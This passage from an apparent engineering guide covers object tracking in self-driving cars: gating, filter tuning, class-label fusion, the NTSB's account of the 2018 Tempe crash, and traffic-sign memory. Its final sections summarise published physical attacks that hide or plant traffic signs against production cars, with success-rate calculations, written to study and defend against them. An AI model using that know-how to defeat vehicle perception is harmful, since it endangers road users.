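| 7 | correct | 0.01 m | −0.53 m/s |

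By the seventh frame the position is almost right, but the car now appears to be drifting the other way at half a metre per second, so one bad frame has affected the planner's input for more than half a second.

The false speed is more harmful than the false position. A prediction module that extends the false 2 m/s for two seconds would predict that the car moves 4 m sideways, which looks like a lane change into the self-driving car's path. If the detector misses the car right after the error, nothing corrects the track, and it is 1.8 m off after five missed frames.

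A gate prevents this error. With one measured coordinate, 99% of correct detections have a d² below 6.63, which is the gate's threshold (9.21 with two coordinates). The expected deviation is 0.5 m, so the 2 m error has a d² of (2/0.5)² = 16 and the gate rejects it. The track coasts for one frame, and the rejected detection may start a tentative track, which the hit count should filter out.

A position error of 1.2 m has a d² of 5.76, so it passes the gate. It moves the track by 0.48 m and adds 1.2 m/s of false speed. The gate rejects only errors above 1.29 m, so some harmful errors get through, and an attacker can exploit this.

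The gate also rejects 1% of correct detections, about one every ten seconds for each object. This is harmless if the track is accurate, but if the track is wrong because the car swerved or an earlier error got through, the gate can reject one correct detection after another while the track moves further from the real car. Blickfeld's default gate accepts 99.95% of correct detections. For a single coordinate, this would widen the limit in the example from 1.29 to 1.74 m.

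### Setting the noise levels

An engineer can make the track smoother by raising V, the assumed measurement noise, which lowers the gain and gives the prediction more weight. The filter then responds more slowly when an object really changes speed. The table varies only the assumed detector error. The process noise stays at a typical random acceleration of about 5 m/s², which produces the gains used above in the first row. The same filter can also track lengthwise motion, so the table includes a car ahead that brakes at 6 m/s².

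| Assumed detector error | Gains (position, speed) | Speed jitter if detections really vary by 0.3 m | Estimated loss of speed after 1 s of braking (true value 6.0 m/s) | Largest error that passes a 99% gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 m | 0.40, 0.10 | 0.38 m/s | 3.8 m/s | 1.3 m |
| 1 m | 0.27, 0.04 | 0.19 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 3.0 m |
| 2 m | 0.20, 0.02 | 0.11 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 5.8 m |

All three settings keep jitter far below the 4.2 m/s error from subtracting successive positions. But with the last setting, the planner's input still overstates the braking car's speed by 4.4 m/s after one second, compared with 2.2 m/s for the first. For a car following closely, that delay is probably worse than some jitter.

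Raising V also widens the gate, because S includes V. The 2 m error that the first filter rejects passes the gates of the other two. In fact, the largest false speed that a single accepted detection can add is the same in all three rows, about 1.3 m/s. For a settled filter of this kind it equals

2.57 × assumed acceleration × time between frames

where 2.57 is the square root of 6.63. V does not appear in the formula, since a lower gain and a wider gate cancel out. Meanwhile, the largest sideways jump grows from 0.5 to 1.2 m. To limit false speeds, an engineer has to lower the assumed acceleration, tighten the gate, or add a fixed distance limit like Autoware's.

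Lowering the assumed acceleration makes manoeuvring objects harder to track. Blickfeld advises users to raise it if the tracker loses fast-moving objects, and notes that this expands the search space for matches. Its default variance of 0.3 m²/s⁴ corresponds to a typical acceleration of 0.55 m/s², less than a tenth of the deceleration in hard braking.

Measuring V is better than guessing it. *RobMOT* compares detected boxes with the labelled positions of the same objects in KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, and takes the spread of the differences as the detector's noise. It adds this noise to S as a separate term from the lidar's own noise. Mathematically that is the same as a larger V, so the benefit comes from using a measured value. The measurement has to be repeated for each new detector. The measured value also describes everyday jitter better than the rare 2 m error,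 which has little effect on an average over thousands of frames.

RobMOT adds this term to keep the tracks of parked cars from drifting. Detected boxes shift slightly around a parked car, and the filter treats some of this shift as movement. When a van then blocks the view, the track moves away from the parked car at that false speed. With one detector, the added term improved HOTA, a score that combines detection and association accuracy, by 4.8% on KITTI's validation recordings.

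Process noise is harder to measure because it depends on what other drivers do. Andersson and Lundberg note that engineers often set filters by intuition and looking at the results, which rarely finds the best values and is hard to reproduce. They used an optimisation program to choose the process noise for simulated radar scenes, and concluded that comparisons between motion models are biased without such tuning. Other researchers learn the settings from data. *CDKF-Track* (2026) calls this a promising way to rely less on preset assumptions about motion and noise, and *Stable at Any Speed* (2025) uses a learned filter that adapts to the self-driving car's own speed. A learned filter still needs testing on events such as emergency braking, which may hardly appear in its training data.

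### Coasting makes a wrong match easier

While a track coasts, the tracker uses the predicted estimate and covariance as the new ones, as *Efficient Online 3D Multi-Camera Multi-Object Tracking and Pose Estimation* (2026) specifies. Each prediction adds Q to the covariance, and uncertainty about speed makes the position more uncertain over time. This increases S, which widens the gate.

For the filter in the first row of the table above:

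| Missed frames in a row | Largest error the gate then accepts | Position gain for the next match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 m | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.4 m | 0.52 |
| 5 | 2.4 m | 0.83 |
| 10 | 4.3 m | 0.95 |
| 20 | 9.2 m | 0.99 |

The gate widens because an unseen car may have braked or turned, so the tracker has to look further from the predicted position to find it again. But after ten missed frames the gate is wider than a lane, so a detection of a different car in the next lane can match the track. The tracker would then report that the missing car, under its old identity, has changed lanes and has a large sideways speed.

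The gain grows too, so a wrong match has a larger effect. The filter in the example rejects a 2 m error as long as it receives a detection of the car in every frame. After four missed frames, the same error passes the gate, moves the track by 1.6 m and adds 2.7 m/s of false speed. This is another reason to keep R small and delete the track before the gate becomes too wide.

A fixed distance limit stops the growth. With Autoware's 2 m limit for cars, a detection in the centre of the next lane could not match the track, however long it had coasted, unless the track had drifted. But if the car brakes at 6 m/s² while out of sight, it is more than 2 m behind its predicted position after about 0.8 seconds. The tracker then cannot match the car to its old track and starts a new one, while the old track remains ahead of the car as a ghost until the tracker deletes it.

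### Allowing for rare large errors

A basic Kalman filter assumes Gaussian noise, which makes large errors extremely rare. If the expected standard deviation is 0.5 m, a residual of 2 m or more should occur about once in 16,000 frames, or every 26 minutes at 10 frames a second. A real detector can produce one much more often, for instance when it puts one box around two cars. Engineers call such errors heavy-tailed.

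A filter can allow for heavy tails by reducing the influence of large residuals. One rule multiplies the residual by

(ν + 1) / (ν + d²)

where a smaller ν means that large errors are more common. With ν = 4 and a d² of 16, the factor is 5/20, so the filter treats a 2 m residual as 0.5 m. A simpler method caps the residual at a fixed size, here 0.75 m.

| Method | False speed from a 1.2 m error | False speed from a 2 m error |
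|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.2 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 99% gate | 1.2 m/s | none, but the frame counts as a miss |
| Residual capped at 0.75 m | 0.75 m/s | 0.75 m/s |
| Heavy-tailed weight, ν = 4 | 0.61 m/s | 0.50 m/s |

The heavy-tailed rule does best on the error that passes the gate, and it hardly delays the response to braking. In the braking example, the residual peaks at about 0.6 m, where the rule reduces the correction by only 9%. The rule also lets a wrong track recover, though slowly. If the track is 2 m from the real car, each correct detection still pulls it back a little, whereas a gate would reject these detections until coasting had widened the gate enough to admit them. In practice a tracker needs a gate as well as the heavy-tailed rule, because it must limit which detections it considers.

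Apollo's "Robust Kalman Filter" uses a threshold to prevent excessive corrections, and makes each correction depend on the quality of the match. It can measure an object's speed from one frame to the next by the shift of a reference point, the box's centre, or the box's corners. If part of a car goes out of view, the visible box may shrink and its centre may move while one corner stays in place. The corner then gives a more accurate speed than the centre.

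### Running several motion models together

A constant-speed model is slow to follow a braking car because braking contradicts it. A tracker can run several models at once and blend their predictions, a method called the interacting multiple model filter, or IMM. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *IMM-MOT*, combine four: constant speed, constant acceleration, and a turning version of each. The probability of model i after a new detection is

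μᵢ = cᵢ Λᵢ / (c₁Λ₁ + c₂Λ₂ + …)

Here Λᵢ is the likelihood of the detection under model i, and cᵢ is the model's probability before the detection, which allows for the chance that the object has just switched to another kind of motion. The blended prediction is the average of the models' predictions, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a filter uses two motion models, constant speed with a probability of 90% and braking with 10%, and assumes a 5% chance of switching between them per frame. If the residual is 0.6 m under the first and 0.1 m under the second, with an expected deviation of 0.5 m for both, the probability of braking rises to 25%. It reaches 43% after a second such frame and 61% after a third. The filter can therefore smooth its estimates while the car cruises and still respond within a few frames when it brakes.

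The same mechanism can make outliers worse. Suppose the second model is for swerving cars and has an expected deviation of 1 m. A single 2 m sideways error fits this model far better than the constant-speed model, and raises the estimated probability of a swerve from 10% to 97%. The swerving model has a higher gain, so the track follows the error more closely than it would with a constant-speed filter alone. Running several models therefore makes it more important to handle outliers first.

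On nuScenes, adding the blended filter raised Liu and colleagues' overall tracking score slightly, from 73.1% to 73.6% on the validation scenes and from 74.2% to 74.9% on the test scenes. More than half of the gain on the test scenes came from pedestrians, although they do not list pedestrians among the five classes that use the filter. Better motion models more plausibly explain the gain for bicycles, which improved most on the validation scenes, from 54.6% to 56.4%.

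A car braking at 6 m/s² falls 0.75 m behind a constant-speed prediction in the half second between annotated nuScenes frames, but only 3 cm behind in a tenth of a second. The gain in matching may therefore be smaller at 10 frames a second. The main advantage at that rate would be a faster estimate of speed, which the planner needs. Andersson and Lundberg's results support using several models for consistency. Across their simulated scenes, a combination of two models performed more evenly than either model alone. They simulated only one type of vehicle and did not study association errors.

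### Using later frames

A single bad position is easy to recognise once the next few frames have arrived. *Foundation4D* processes a complete recording, so it can run a smoother backwards through each track and use later detections to correct earlier positions and speeds. It also links detections in two passes. The first deletes unmatched tracks early to avoid wrong links, and the second allows longer gaps to reconnect the resulting track fragments.

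A moving car can use a short window of recent frames, but it can't wait for the end of the recording. The median of the last five residuals would remove the 2 m error entirely, even if two of the five frames contained such an error. But the middle of that window is 0.2 seconds old, and a self-driving car at 20 m/s travels 4 m in that time. The tracker can predict forward to the present, but it would take longer to detect real braking.

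The tracker can use the window better by publishing the current estimate at once and correcting the track's recent history as new frames arrive. The corrected history gives a better speed estimate for the next prediction, so the false 2 m/s can end sooner. This does not help the first frame after an error, because the later frames have not arrived yet.

### Checking against a second sensor

A second sensor can expose an error in the same frame. If a camera and a lidar both locate the car but only one of them is 2 m off, their positions will disagree. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that combining the two sensors filters out lidar errors that conflict with the camera image, but not errors consistent with both.

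How easily a camera can detect a position error depends on the error's direction. At a distance of 40 m, a 2 m sideways error shifts the car's direction from the camera by almost 3 degrees, which is easy to detect. A 2 m error in distance leaves that direction unchanged and alters the car's apparent size by only about 5%. Radar is a better check on distance errors because it measures distance and radial speed directly. If a lidar error makes the car ahead appear to jump 2 m closer in a tenth of a second, the lidar positions imply a 20 m/s change in its speed relative to the self-driving car, which the radar would not show.

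Adding the second sensor's detections to the filter helps much less than checking whether the two sensors disagree. In the running example, without a gate, a correct detection from a second, equally accurate sensor in the same frame reduces the sideways jump from 0.8 to 0.57 m. To remove the error, the tracker has to reject the wrong detection. When the sensors disagree, the tracker cannot tell from the detections alone which one is wrong, so it has to use its prediction to decide. This works well for an object it has followed for some time, but a newly detected object has no reliable prediction yet.

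## Combining class labels over time, and the 2018 Tempe crash

A Kalman filter can blend two positions, but class labels such as "pedestrian" and "truck" have no meaningful average, so the tracker needs a different rule for combining them. The class can determine which motion model the tracker uses, which detections may match the track, and where the prediction module expects the object to go. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman whom its sensors had first detected 5.6 seconds earlier. Its software kept changing her class, and each time it did, it stopped using her earlier movement to predict her path.

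### Ways to hold a class

The simplest rule copies the detector's latest label. It corrects a mistake as soon as the detector does, but it passes every wrong label to the planner. A majority vote over all the labels so far hides isolated errors, but it gives a low-confidence label as much weight as a high-confidence one.

Bayes' rule, which can update the probability that an object exists, can also update a probability for each class. For two classes, the update is easiest to follow as odds:

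new odds = old odds × P(label if pedestrian) / P(label if cyclist)

Suppose a detector labels each object "pedestrian" or "cyclist" and is right 80% of the time for both. The label "pedestrian" is then 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely for a pedestrian as for a cyclist, so it multiplies the odds that the object is a pedestrian by 4. The label "cyclist" divides them by 4. If the object is a pedestrian and the tracker starts at even odds, five right labels and one wrong one make the odds 4⁵/4 = 256 to 1 that it is a pedestrian. If ten wrong labels follow five right ones, the odds are 4¹⁰/4⁵ = 1,024 to 1 that it is a cyclist.

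*Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) applies the same idea to the probabilities from an animal classifier. It multiplies each class's probabilities across frames, then rescales the results to add up to one. It uses logarithms for the calculation because a long product of small numbers can round to zero.

This method can produce false confidence if the classifier's probabilities reflect how common each class was in its training data. If 90% of the training examples were vehicles and 10% were pedestrians, the classifier may output those percentages for an object too blurred to identify. Multiplying ten such outputs gives odds of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1, that the object is a vehicle, with no evidence that it is one. Dividing each class's probability by that class's share of the training examples before multiplying removes this error.

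If the detector outputs only a label, the tracker needs a confusion matrix, which lists how often the detector gives each label to objects of each class. In MathWorks' *Introduction to Class Fusion and Classification-Aided Tracking*, one simulated detector recognises cars and trucks well but gives the label "bicycle" to 30% of bicycles, 30% of pedestrians and 3% of cars and trucks. If all four classes are equally likely beforehand, an object labelled "bicycle" has a 45% chance of being a bicycle, a 45% chance of being a pedestrian and about a 5% chance of being each of the others. More "bicycle" labels from this detector would rule out a car or truck but never tell a bicycle from a pedestrian. A second detector in the example can tell them apart, and one "bicycle" label from it raises the probability of a bicycle to 91%.

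Even without the second detector, the tracker assigns a 91% probability to the object being a pedestrian or a bicycle. A planner could slow down for either, but only if the tracker sends it all the class probabilities. The two classes are about equally likely, so choosing one would be close to random.

### Forgetting old labels

*Extended target tracking utilizing machine-learning software* (2023), which also classifies animals, weighs each new measurement with a gain K between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, such an update is

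new probability = (1 − K) × old probability + K × measured probability

With a fixed K of 0.2, each label's influence shrinks by a fifth in every later frame. The paper instead lets K fall towards zero as the track ages, because an object seen for a long time is unlikely to change class. But the tracker's estimate may have been wrong from the start, and a shrinking K makes it increasingly hard to correct, so in a car K should have a lower limit above zero.

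A Bayesian update can also discount old labels if it allows a small chance in every frame that the class has changed. Apollo combines the detector's class probabilities with a learned confusion matrix and with rates of class change learned from a large number of recorded trajectories. The Viterbi algorithm then finds the most probable sequence of classes for the whole track. Suppose a change has a 1% chance per frame and the detector is right 80% of the time. The odds that the class has changed then start at 1 to 99, and each label for the new class multiplies them by 4. Three such labels (4³ = 64) are not enough to change the class, but four (256) are, however long the track has held its old class.

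The next table compares the rules for the 80% detector, starting from even odds. The rule in the fourth row updates the odds frame by frame with the same 1% chance of a change, but without the Viterbi search.

| Rule | Support for the right class after five right labels and one wrong | Right labels needed to correct the class after 50 wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Latest label | none | 1 |
| Majority vote over all frames | 5 votes to 1 | 51 |
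| Bayesian update | 256 to 1 | 51 |
| Bayesian update, 1% chance of change per frame | 17 to 1 | 3 |
| Fixed gain, K = 0.2 | 2 to 1 | 4 |

The last two rules recover quickly, but three or four wrong labels in a row can also overturn a correct class.

### Repeated labels are weaker evidence than they look

The Bayesian update multiplies the factors because it assumes that errors in different frames are independent, given the object's true class. Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, explain why this assumption is wrong. If a robot stands still and looks at a scene that doesn't change, its detector will give almost the same answer for every image. They expect images beyond the first handful to add no new information.

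Suppose whatever confuses the 80% detector lasts for a full second, so ten labels in a row are either all right or all wrong. The ten labels then provide no more evidence than one, and the true odds that they are right are 4 to 1. The Bayesian update still multiplies the odds by 4 for each label, giving 4¹⁰ to 1, or more than a million to 1. A planner that trusted this figure would treat a one-in-five chance of error as less than one in a million.

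*Efficient and accurate object detection with simultaneous classification and tracking* (2020), which classifies cars, pedestrians and cyclists from lidar points, also warns about overconfidence from counting evidence twice. Once its tracker's confidence in a class passes a threshold, it fixes the class and stops classifying the object. This saves computation but is risky if the confidence is inflated. At 10 frames a second, four identical labels from the 80% detector would pass a 99% threshold in 0.4 seconds. If errors last a second, about one object in five would get a wrong class that no later label could correct.

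Velez and colleagues modeled how strongly their robot's detector outputs from different viewpoints were correlated, so that a second look from nearly the same place counted for less. The robot looked for doors and signs indoors and could take a detour for a better view. A car can't take such detours, but its tracker can give less weight to labels from similar views. A cruder correction is to measure how long label errors usually last and reduce each label's effect on the odds to match. If errors last ten frames, each label from the 80% detector should multiply the odds by 4^(1/10), or about 1.15, instead of 4.

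The assumption of independence does the most harm when the first labels are wrong. Suppose the detector labels a distant pedestrian as a vehicle 30 times over three seconds, then gets the class right as the car approaches. The plain Bayesian update takes 30 correct labels, or another three seconds, to return to even odds. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 60 m in that time.

The tracker can shorten this delay in two ways. It can cap the odds, as it can for existence. With a cap of 99 to 1, four correct labels are enough to change the class. It can also use a separate confusion matrix for each range of distances. If the detector is right only 55% of the time at long range, the 30 wrong labels produce odds of about 400 to 1. Three correct labels from closer range, where the detector is right 95% of the time, outweigh them.

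Some sensors detect an object without recognising what it is. Autoware has a setting for each input that specifies whether the tracker can trust its classification. Developers of Autoware.Auto, a separate version of the system, reported in *Decay the classification of a tracked object when classification is not observed* that tracks kept their last observed class indefinitely when no new class information arrived. They suggested letting the class slowly decay to "unknown". This is sensible, provided that the planner still responds to unknown objects.

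### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 with a developmental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was travelling at about 45 mph on North Mill Avenue. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left, where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did. The table follows the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

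| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | static | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and along the left lane | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static | none |
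| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | none |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | recognises an emergency and starts suppressing braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The car had begun to slow slightly before the emergency because its route included a right turn ahead. The system reported no sensor failures and continued to track the woman until the crash, without the long run of misses that would delete a track. Its estimates of her position were good enough to place her outside the car's lane and later inside it.

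### How a change of class erased her movement

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system predicted each object's path by combining its earlier positions with a goal that depended on its class. The usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along the lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the system predicted that it would stay where it was. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path.

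The system therefore treated the woman as stationary after most changes of class. When a class lasted long enough to build up some history, the system predicted that she would travel along the lane. Neither prediction took her into the car's path, although she was walking towards it. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system assumed she was static and so planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

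The discarded positions could have shown this movement. If she was walking at 1.4 m/s and each position had a typical error of 0.3 m, two positions one second apart would have given her speed to within about 0.4 m/s. The lidar first detected her 5.2 seconds before impact, so a tracker that kept her positions could have shown that she was crossing by 4.2 seconds before impact. The car was then about 80 m away, travelling at about 20 m/s, and could have stopped with a moderate deceleration of 20²/(2 × 80) = 2.5 m/s².

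Keeping the history might not have been enough by itself. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the system used a fraction of a second of history and still predicted that she would travel along the lane. With a longer history, her sideways movement might have outweighed the goal, but the NTSB's documents do not show whether it would have.

The second fault was that the system had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only if it continually classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. A correct and stable label might therefore have let the system predict her crossing without such a goal. A suitable goal might also have made up for some of the missing history.

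Uber had reason to expect someone to cross there. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from these limitations.

### One second without braking

The system could still have lessened the impact after it recognised the emergency. But Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second when avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of deceleration, or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that the delay was meant to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres.

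Uber's filter, like the hit count, delays action to give errors time to disappear. A tracker with H = 4 at 10 frames a second usually adds its 0.3-second delay when an object first comes into view, often far away, but Uber's filter added a full second when the car had the least distance left. If a system has both filters, the delays add up.

A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 28.6 m to stop at 7 m/s². If an obstacle appears at that distance and the filter makes the car wait one second, 8.6 m remain, and stopping would take 23 m/s², far more than tyres can provide. Waiting always increases the braking required for an obstacle that stays in the way. The system was designed to brake after the pause only if its permitted braking could still prevent the collision, so in practice it could brake hard only if the hazard had eased in the meantime.

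If a collision was unavoidable, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact speed. The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency, but the system gave no alert when the suppression began.

Removing the pause alone would probably not have saved the woman. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m away when the emergency began. If the system had braked at once but increased its deceleration no faster than 5 m/s³, the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. Both estimates ignore any delay in the brakes. The system had a better chance to prevent the crash in the preceding four seconds, when gentle braking would have been enough.

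### The operator and the disabled backup

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver could have seen the pedestrian 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of a curve, and could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds.

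The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, among other factors. People who watch a system that usually works tend to stop paying attention, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. An engineer who relies on a human to catch the tracker's errors therefore has to show that the human will be watching when an error occurs.

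The Volvo's own emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber disabled it during automated driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for which system to follow if their commands conflicted. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Even so, a second system that doesn't share the first one's history or class labels can catch errors that the first one keeps making.

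### What Uber changed and what its simulation tested

Uber's later software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. It no longer suppressed emergency braking, and it braked hard even when that could only reduce the impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after ending the suppression, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. That result may not hold at 45 mph, because a car at that speed has to react to objects much further away, where detections are less reliable.

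Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. The software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact and avoided the crash.

The new version also contained other changes, so the simulation can't show how much the preserved history contributed. It may hardly have tested that change, because the software classified the woman correctly soon after first detecting her, and a correct label that stays the same doesn't cause the system to discard the history. A more informative test would feed the original sequence of labels to two versions of the software that differ only in whether they keep the history.

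### Keeping the motion when the label changes

The main design rule from Tempe is that a tracker should keep an object's motion history when its class label changes. The track should store positions and speed separately from the class, so that a new label changes only the class probabilities. Association should also allow for label changes, because a tracker that does not match detections with different labels will start a new track and lose the history. The association features that Apollo lists avoid this problem because they compare motion and shape but not class.

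Labels can still help to tell close objects apart. The tracker in MathWorks' example computes

total cost = (1 − w) × motion cost + w × class cost

where w sets the weight of the label. For six simulated targets moving in close formation, the best result came from w = 0.7, but relying on labels alone produced false matches. Traffic is usually less crowded than that formation, so a lower weight would be a reasonable starting point. Either way, a wrong label makes the correct match more expensive without forbidding it.

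Autoware partly follows the rule. It runs a pedestrian model and a bicycle model side by side on the same track, so a person whose label switches between the two keeps one history. It does the same with its models for cars and large vehicles. But its default settings don't allow matches between these two groups, and an unknown object can match only another unknown object. The labels in Tempe were vehicle, other and bicycle, which belong to three separate groups, so by the matching table alone, each switch between them would start a new track.

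Another Autoware component, *detection_by_tracker*, partly closes this gap. It takes a cluster of lidar points labelled unknown and fits it to the size of an existing track, so the system can keep detecting the object. This helps when an object's label changes from a known class to unknown, but not when it changes from vehicle to bicycle.

The planner also has to respond to an obstacle whose class is uncertain. By default, Autoware estimates the speed of unknown objects but does not publish it. This caution is defensible because the software may split one object's lidar points into two clusters in one frame and merge them in the next, which makes a stationary object appear to move. If the planner reacted to every such apparent movement, it would often brake unnecessarily.

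It can filter out most of these false speeds by requiring movement large compared with the position error. A jump of 0.4 m between two frames may come from a change in the cluster, but steady movement of 1.4 m over a second probably does not. Once an object passes this test, the prediction module should always include a path that continues its measured motion, alongside any paths that its possible classes suggest. In Tempe, that path would have led across the car's lane whether the label was vehicle, bicycle or other.

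An engineer can check this by replaying recorded drives and changing only the labels. In a recording of a pedestrian crossing the road, the engineer might replace some of the pedestrian's labels with "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown". The system should still predict the crossing after each change, and the car should start to brake at nearly the same time.

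## Remembering traffic signs by place

A tracker can keep an unseen traffic sign on its list far longer than an unseen car or pedestrian, because the sign doesn't move. An unseen car may brake or turn, and within two seconds its track can be 12 m off. For a sign, the only error that grows is in the self-driving car's estimate of its own movement. If the car measures its travel to within 1%, the tracked position of a sign first seen 50 m ahead will have drifted by at most half a metre when the car reaches it. While the car is standing in a queue, the error hardly grows. A sign is also very unlikely to be removed within a minute, so a missed detection usually means that something blocked the view or that the detector failed.

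A system can use place-based memory, which holds a detected sign until the car passes its location, however long that takes. A timer is a poor substitute because traffic can delay the car. If a car detects a stop sign and then waits 50 seconds behind other cars, a 30-second limit deletes the sign before the car reaches the stop line.

A speed limit takes effect when the car passes the sign, whereas a stop sign no longer applies after that point. According to Mazda's *Traffic Sign Display Indication*, a page of an owner's manual, the car displays a speed limit from the camera once it has recognised the sign and driven past it. The system therefore has to remember the reading from when it recognises the sign until the car passes it. It then needs a second kind of memory, because the limit applies to the road ahead until something cancels it.

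### Tests on production cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), an NDSS 2025 security conference paper, tested the sign recognition of four production cars. After a sign was visible for 1 to 3 seconds and then hidden, three of the cars still had it in memory 60 seconds later, while the fourth had no such memory. A tracker with a reserved age of six frames would have deleted the sign after 0.6 seconds.

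The researchers also tried published attacks on these cars. Some attacks hide a real sign from the detector, usually with stickers or a printed pattern, and others make the detector report a sign that isn't there. The researchers tested 30 combinations of altered sign and car, three times each. The attacks succeeded in two combinations (6.67%), while the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6%.

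Place-based memory might explain much of that gap, because a car that has detected a sign once does not need to detect it again. But both successful attacks were on a car with this memory, and every attack on the one car without it failed. If memory were the main protection, the car without it should have been the easiest to fool. However, one car is a small sample, and its detector may have been harder to attack.

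Another likely reason is that an attack designed on one detector often fails on others. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an older false-sign attack in digital simulation. The attack fooled the detector it was designed on in 98.6% of cases, but the seven others in only 0.5% to 20.4%. But *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported signs that consistently fooled a production car's commercial system on the road.

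### One success or every success

The effect of memory is easier to see in a calculation than in the car tests. Suppose the system has m chances to memorise a sign as the car approaches, and an attack succeeds independently at each chance with probability x.

To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time, because a single correct reading puts the sign in memory. The probability of that is

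x × x × … × x = xᵐ

To plant a false sign, the attack needs to succeed only once. It fails altogether only if it fails at every chance, which has probability (1 − x)ᵐ, so it succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

The paper uses values of m from 2 to 5. With two chances, an attack that works half the time has a 25% probability of hiding a sign and a 75% probability of planting one. With five chances, the probabilities are 3% and 97%.

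The same formulas apply to ordinary errors. If a detector misses a real sign at 20% of its chances, the probability that it misses the sign at all five chances is 0.03%. If it reports a false sign at 2% of its chances, the probability of at least one false report in five chances is almost 10%. If one reading is enough to memorise a sign, a longer memory therefore suppresses misses but amplifies false detections.

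For three published hiding attacks, the researchers recalculated the success rates to allow for memory:

| Published success rate | Revised rate | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 56.8% | 6.6% | about an eighth |
| 87.1% | 45.1% | about half |
| 47.5% | 5.2% | about a ninth |

Memory helps much more against a mediocre attack than against a good one. An attack's success also varies with distance, which makes hiding a sign harder than the attack's average success rate suggests. For example, an attack that always works at long range but only 40% of the time close up averages 70%. Two chances at 70% would hide the sign both times with 49% probability, but this attack does so with only 40% probability (1 × 0.4).

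A car must also read a stop sign early enough to brake. At 35 mph it needs about 36 m to stop at a gentle 3.4 m/s², so a first reading at 10 m comes too late. An engineer should count only the chances to read the sign that leave enough room to brake. The same limit applies to false stop signs. In simulations by Ma and colleagues, the older attack worked only at short range and never made the car stop, while their own attack, which the detector read as a stop sign from much further away, made it stop in all ten runs. A false speed limit can do harm even if the system reads it at the last moment, because the limit applies after the car has passed the sign.

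### Errors that last for the whole approach

The formulas assume that the outcomes of the chances are independent. But the detector, the weather and any sticker on the sign usually stay the same throughout the approach, so errors tend to recur, as they do with class labels. If all five chances have the same outcome, an attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of hiding a sign and a 50% chance of planting one, with or without memory.

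Real cases should lie somewhere in between. Suppose that in half of all approaches one lasting condition decides all five outcomes, and in the other half the outcomes are independent. The chance of hiding a sign is then

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 3% = about 27%

and the chance of planting one is about 73%. A moderate amount of correlation therefore makes hiding almost nine times as likely as the independent formula suggests.

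A later test shows that a lasting cause of error can stop production cars from recognising a sign. In *Trapped by Their Own Light* (2025), Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues put patches of retroreflective material on signs. By day the patches match the colour of the sign, but at night they reflect a car's headlights back towards it and change how the sign appears in the camera image. The researchers drove a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan e-Note towards a Japanese 30 km/h sign, 20 times each. The patches reduced the Yaris's recognition rate from 95% of runs to 40%, and the e-Note's from 90% to 25%.

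Tsuruoka and colleagues note that no attack on a speed-limit sign had worked on a production car in the earlier tests. They attribute the new attack's success to the patch staying active for as long as the headlights shine on it. They also suggest that memory explains why the attack worked less often on the production cars than on research detectors. Differences between the detectors could also explain this.

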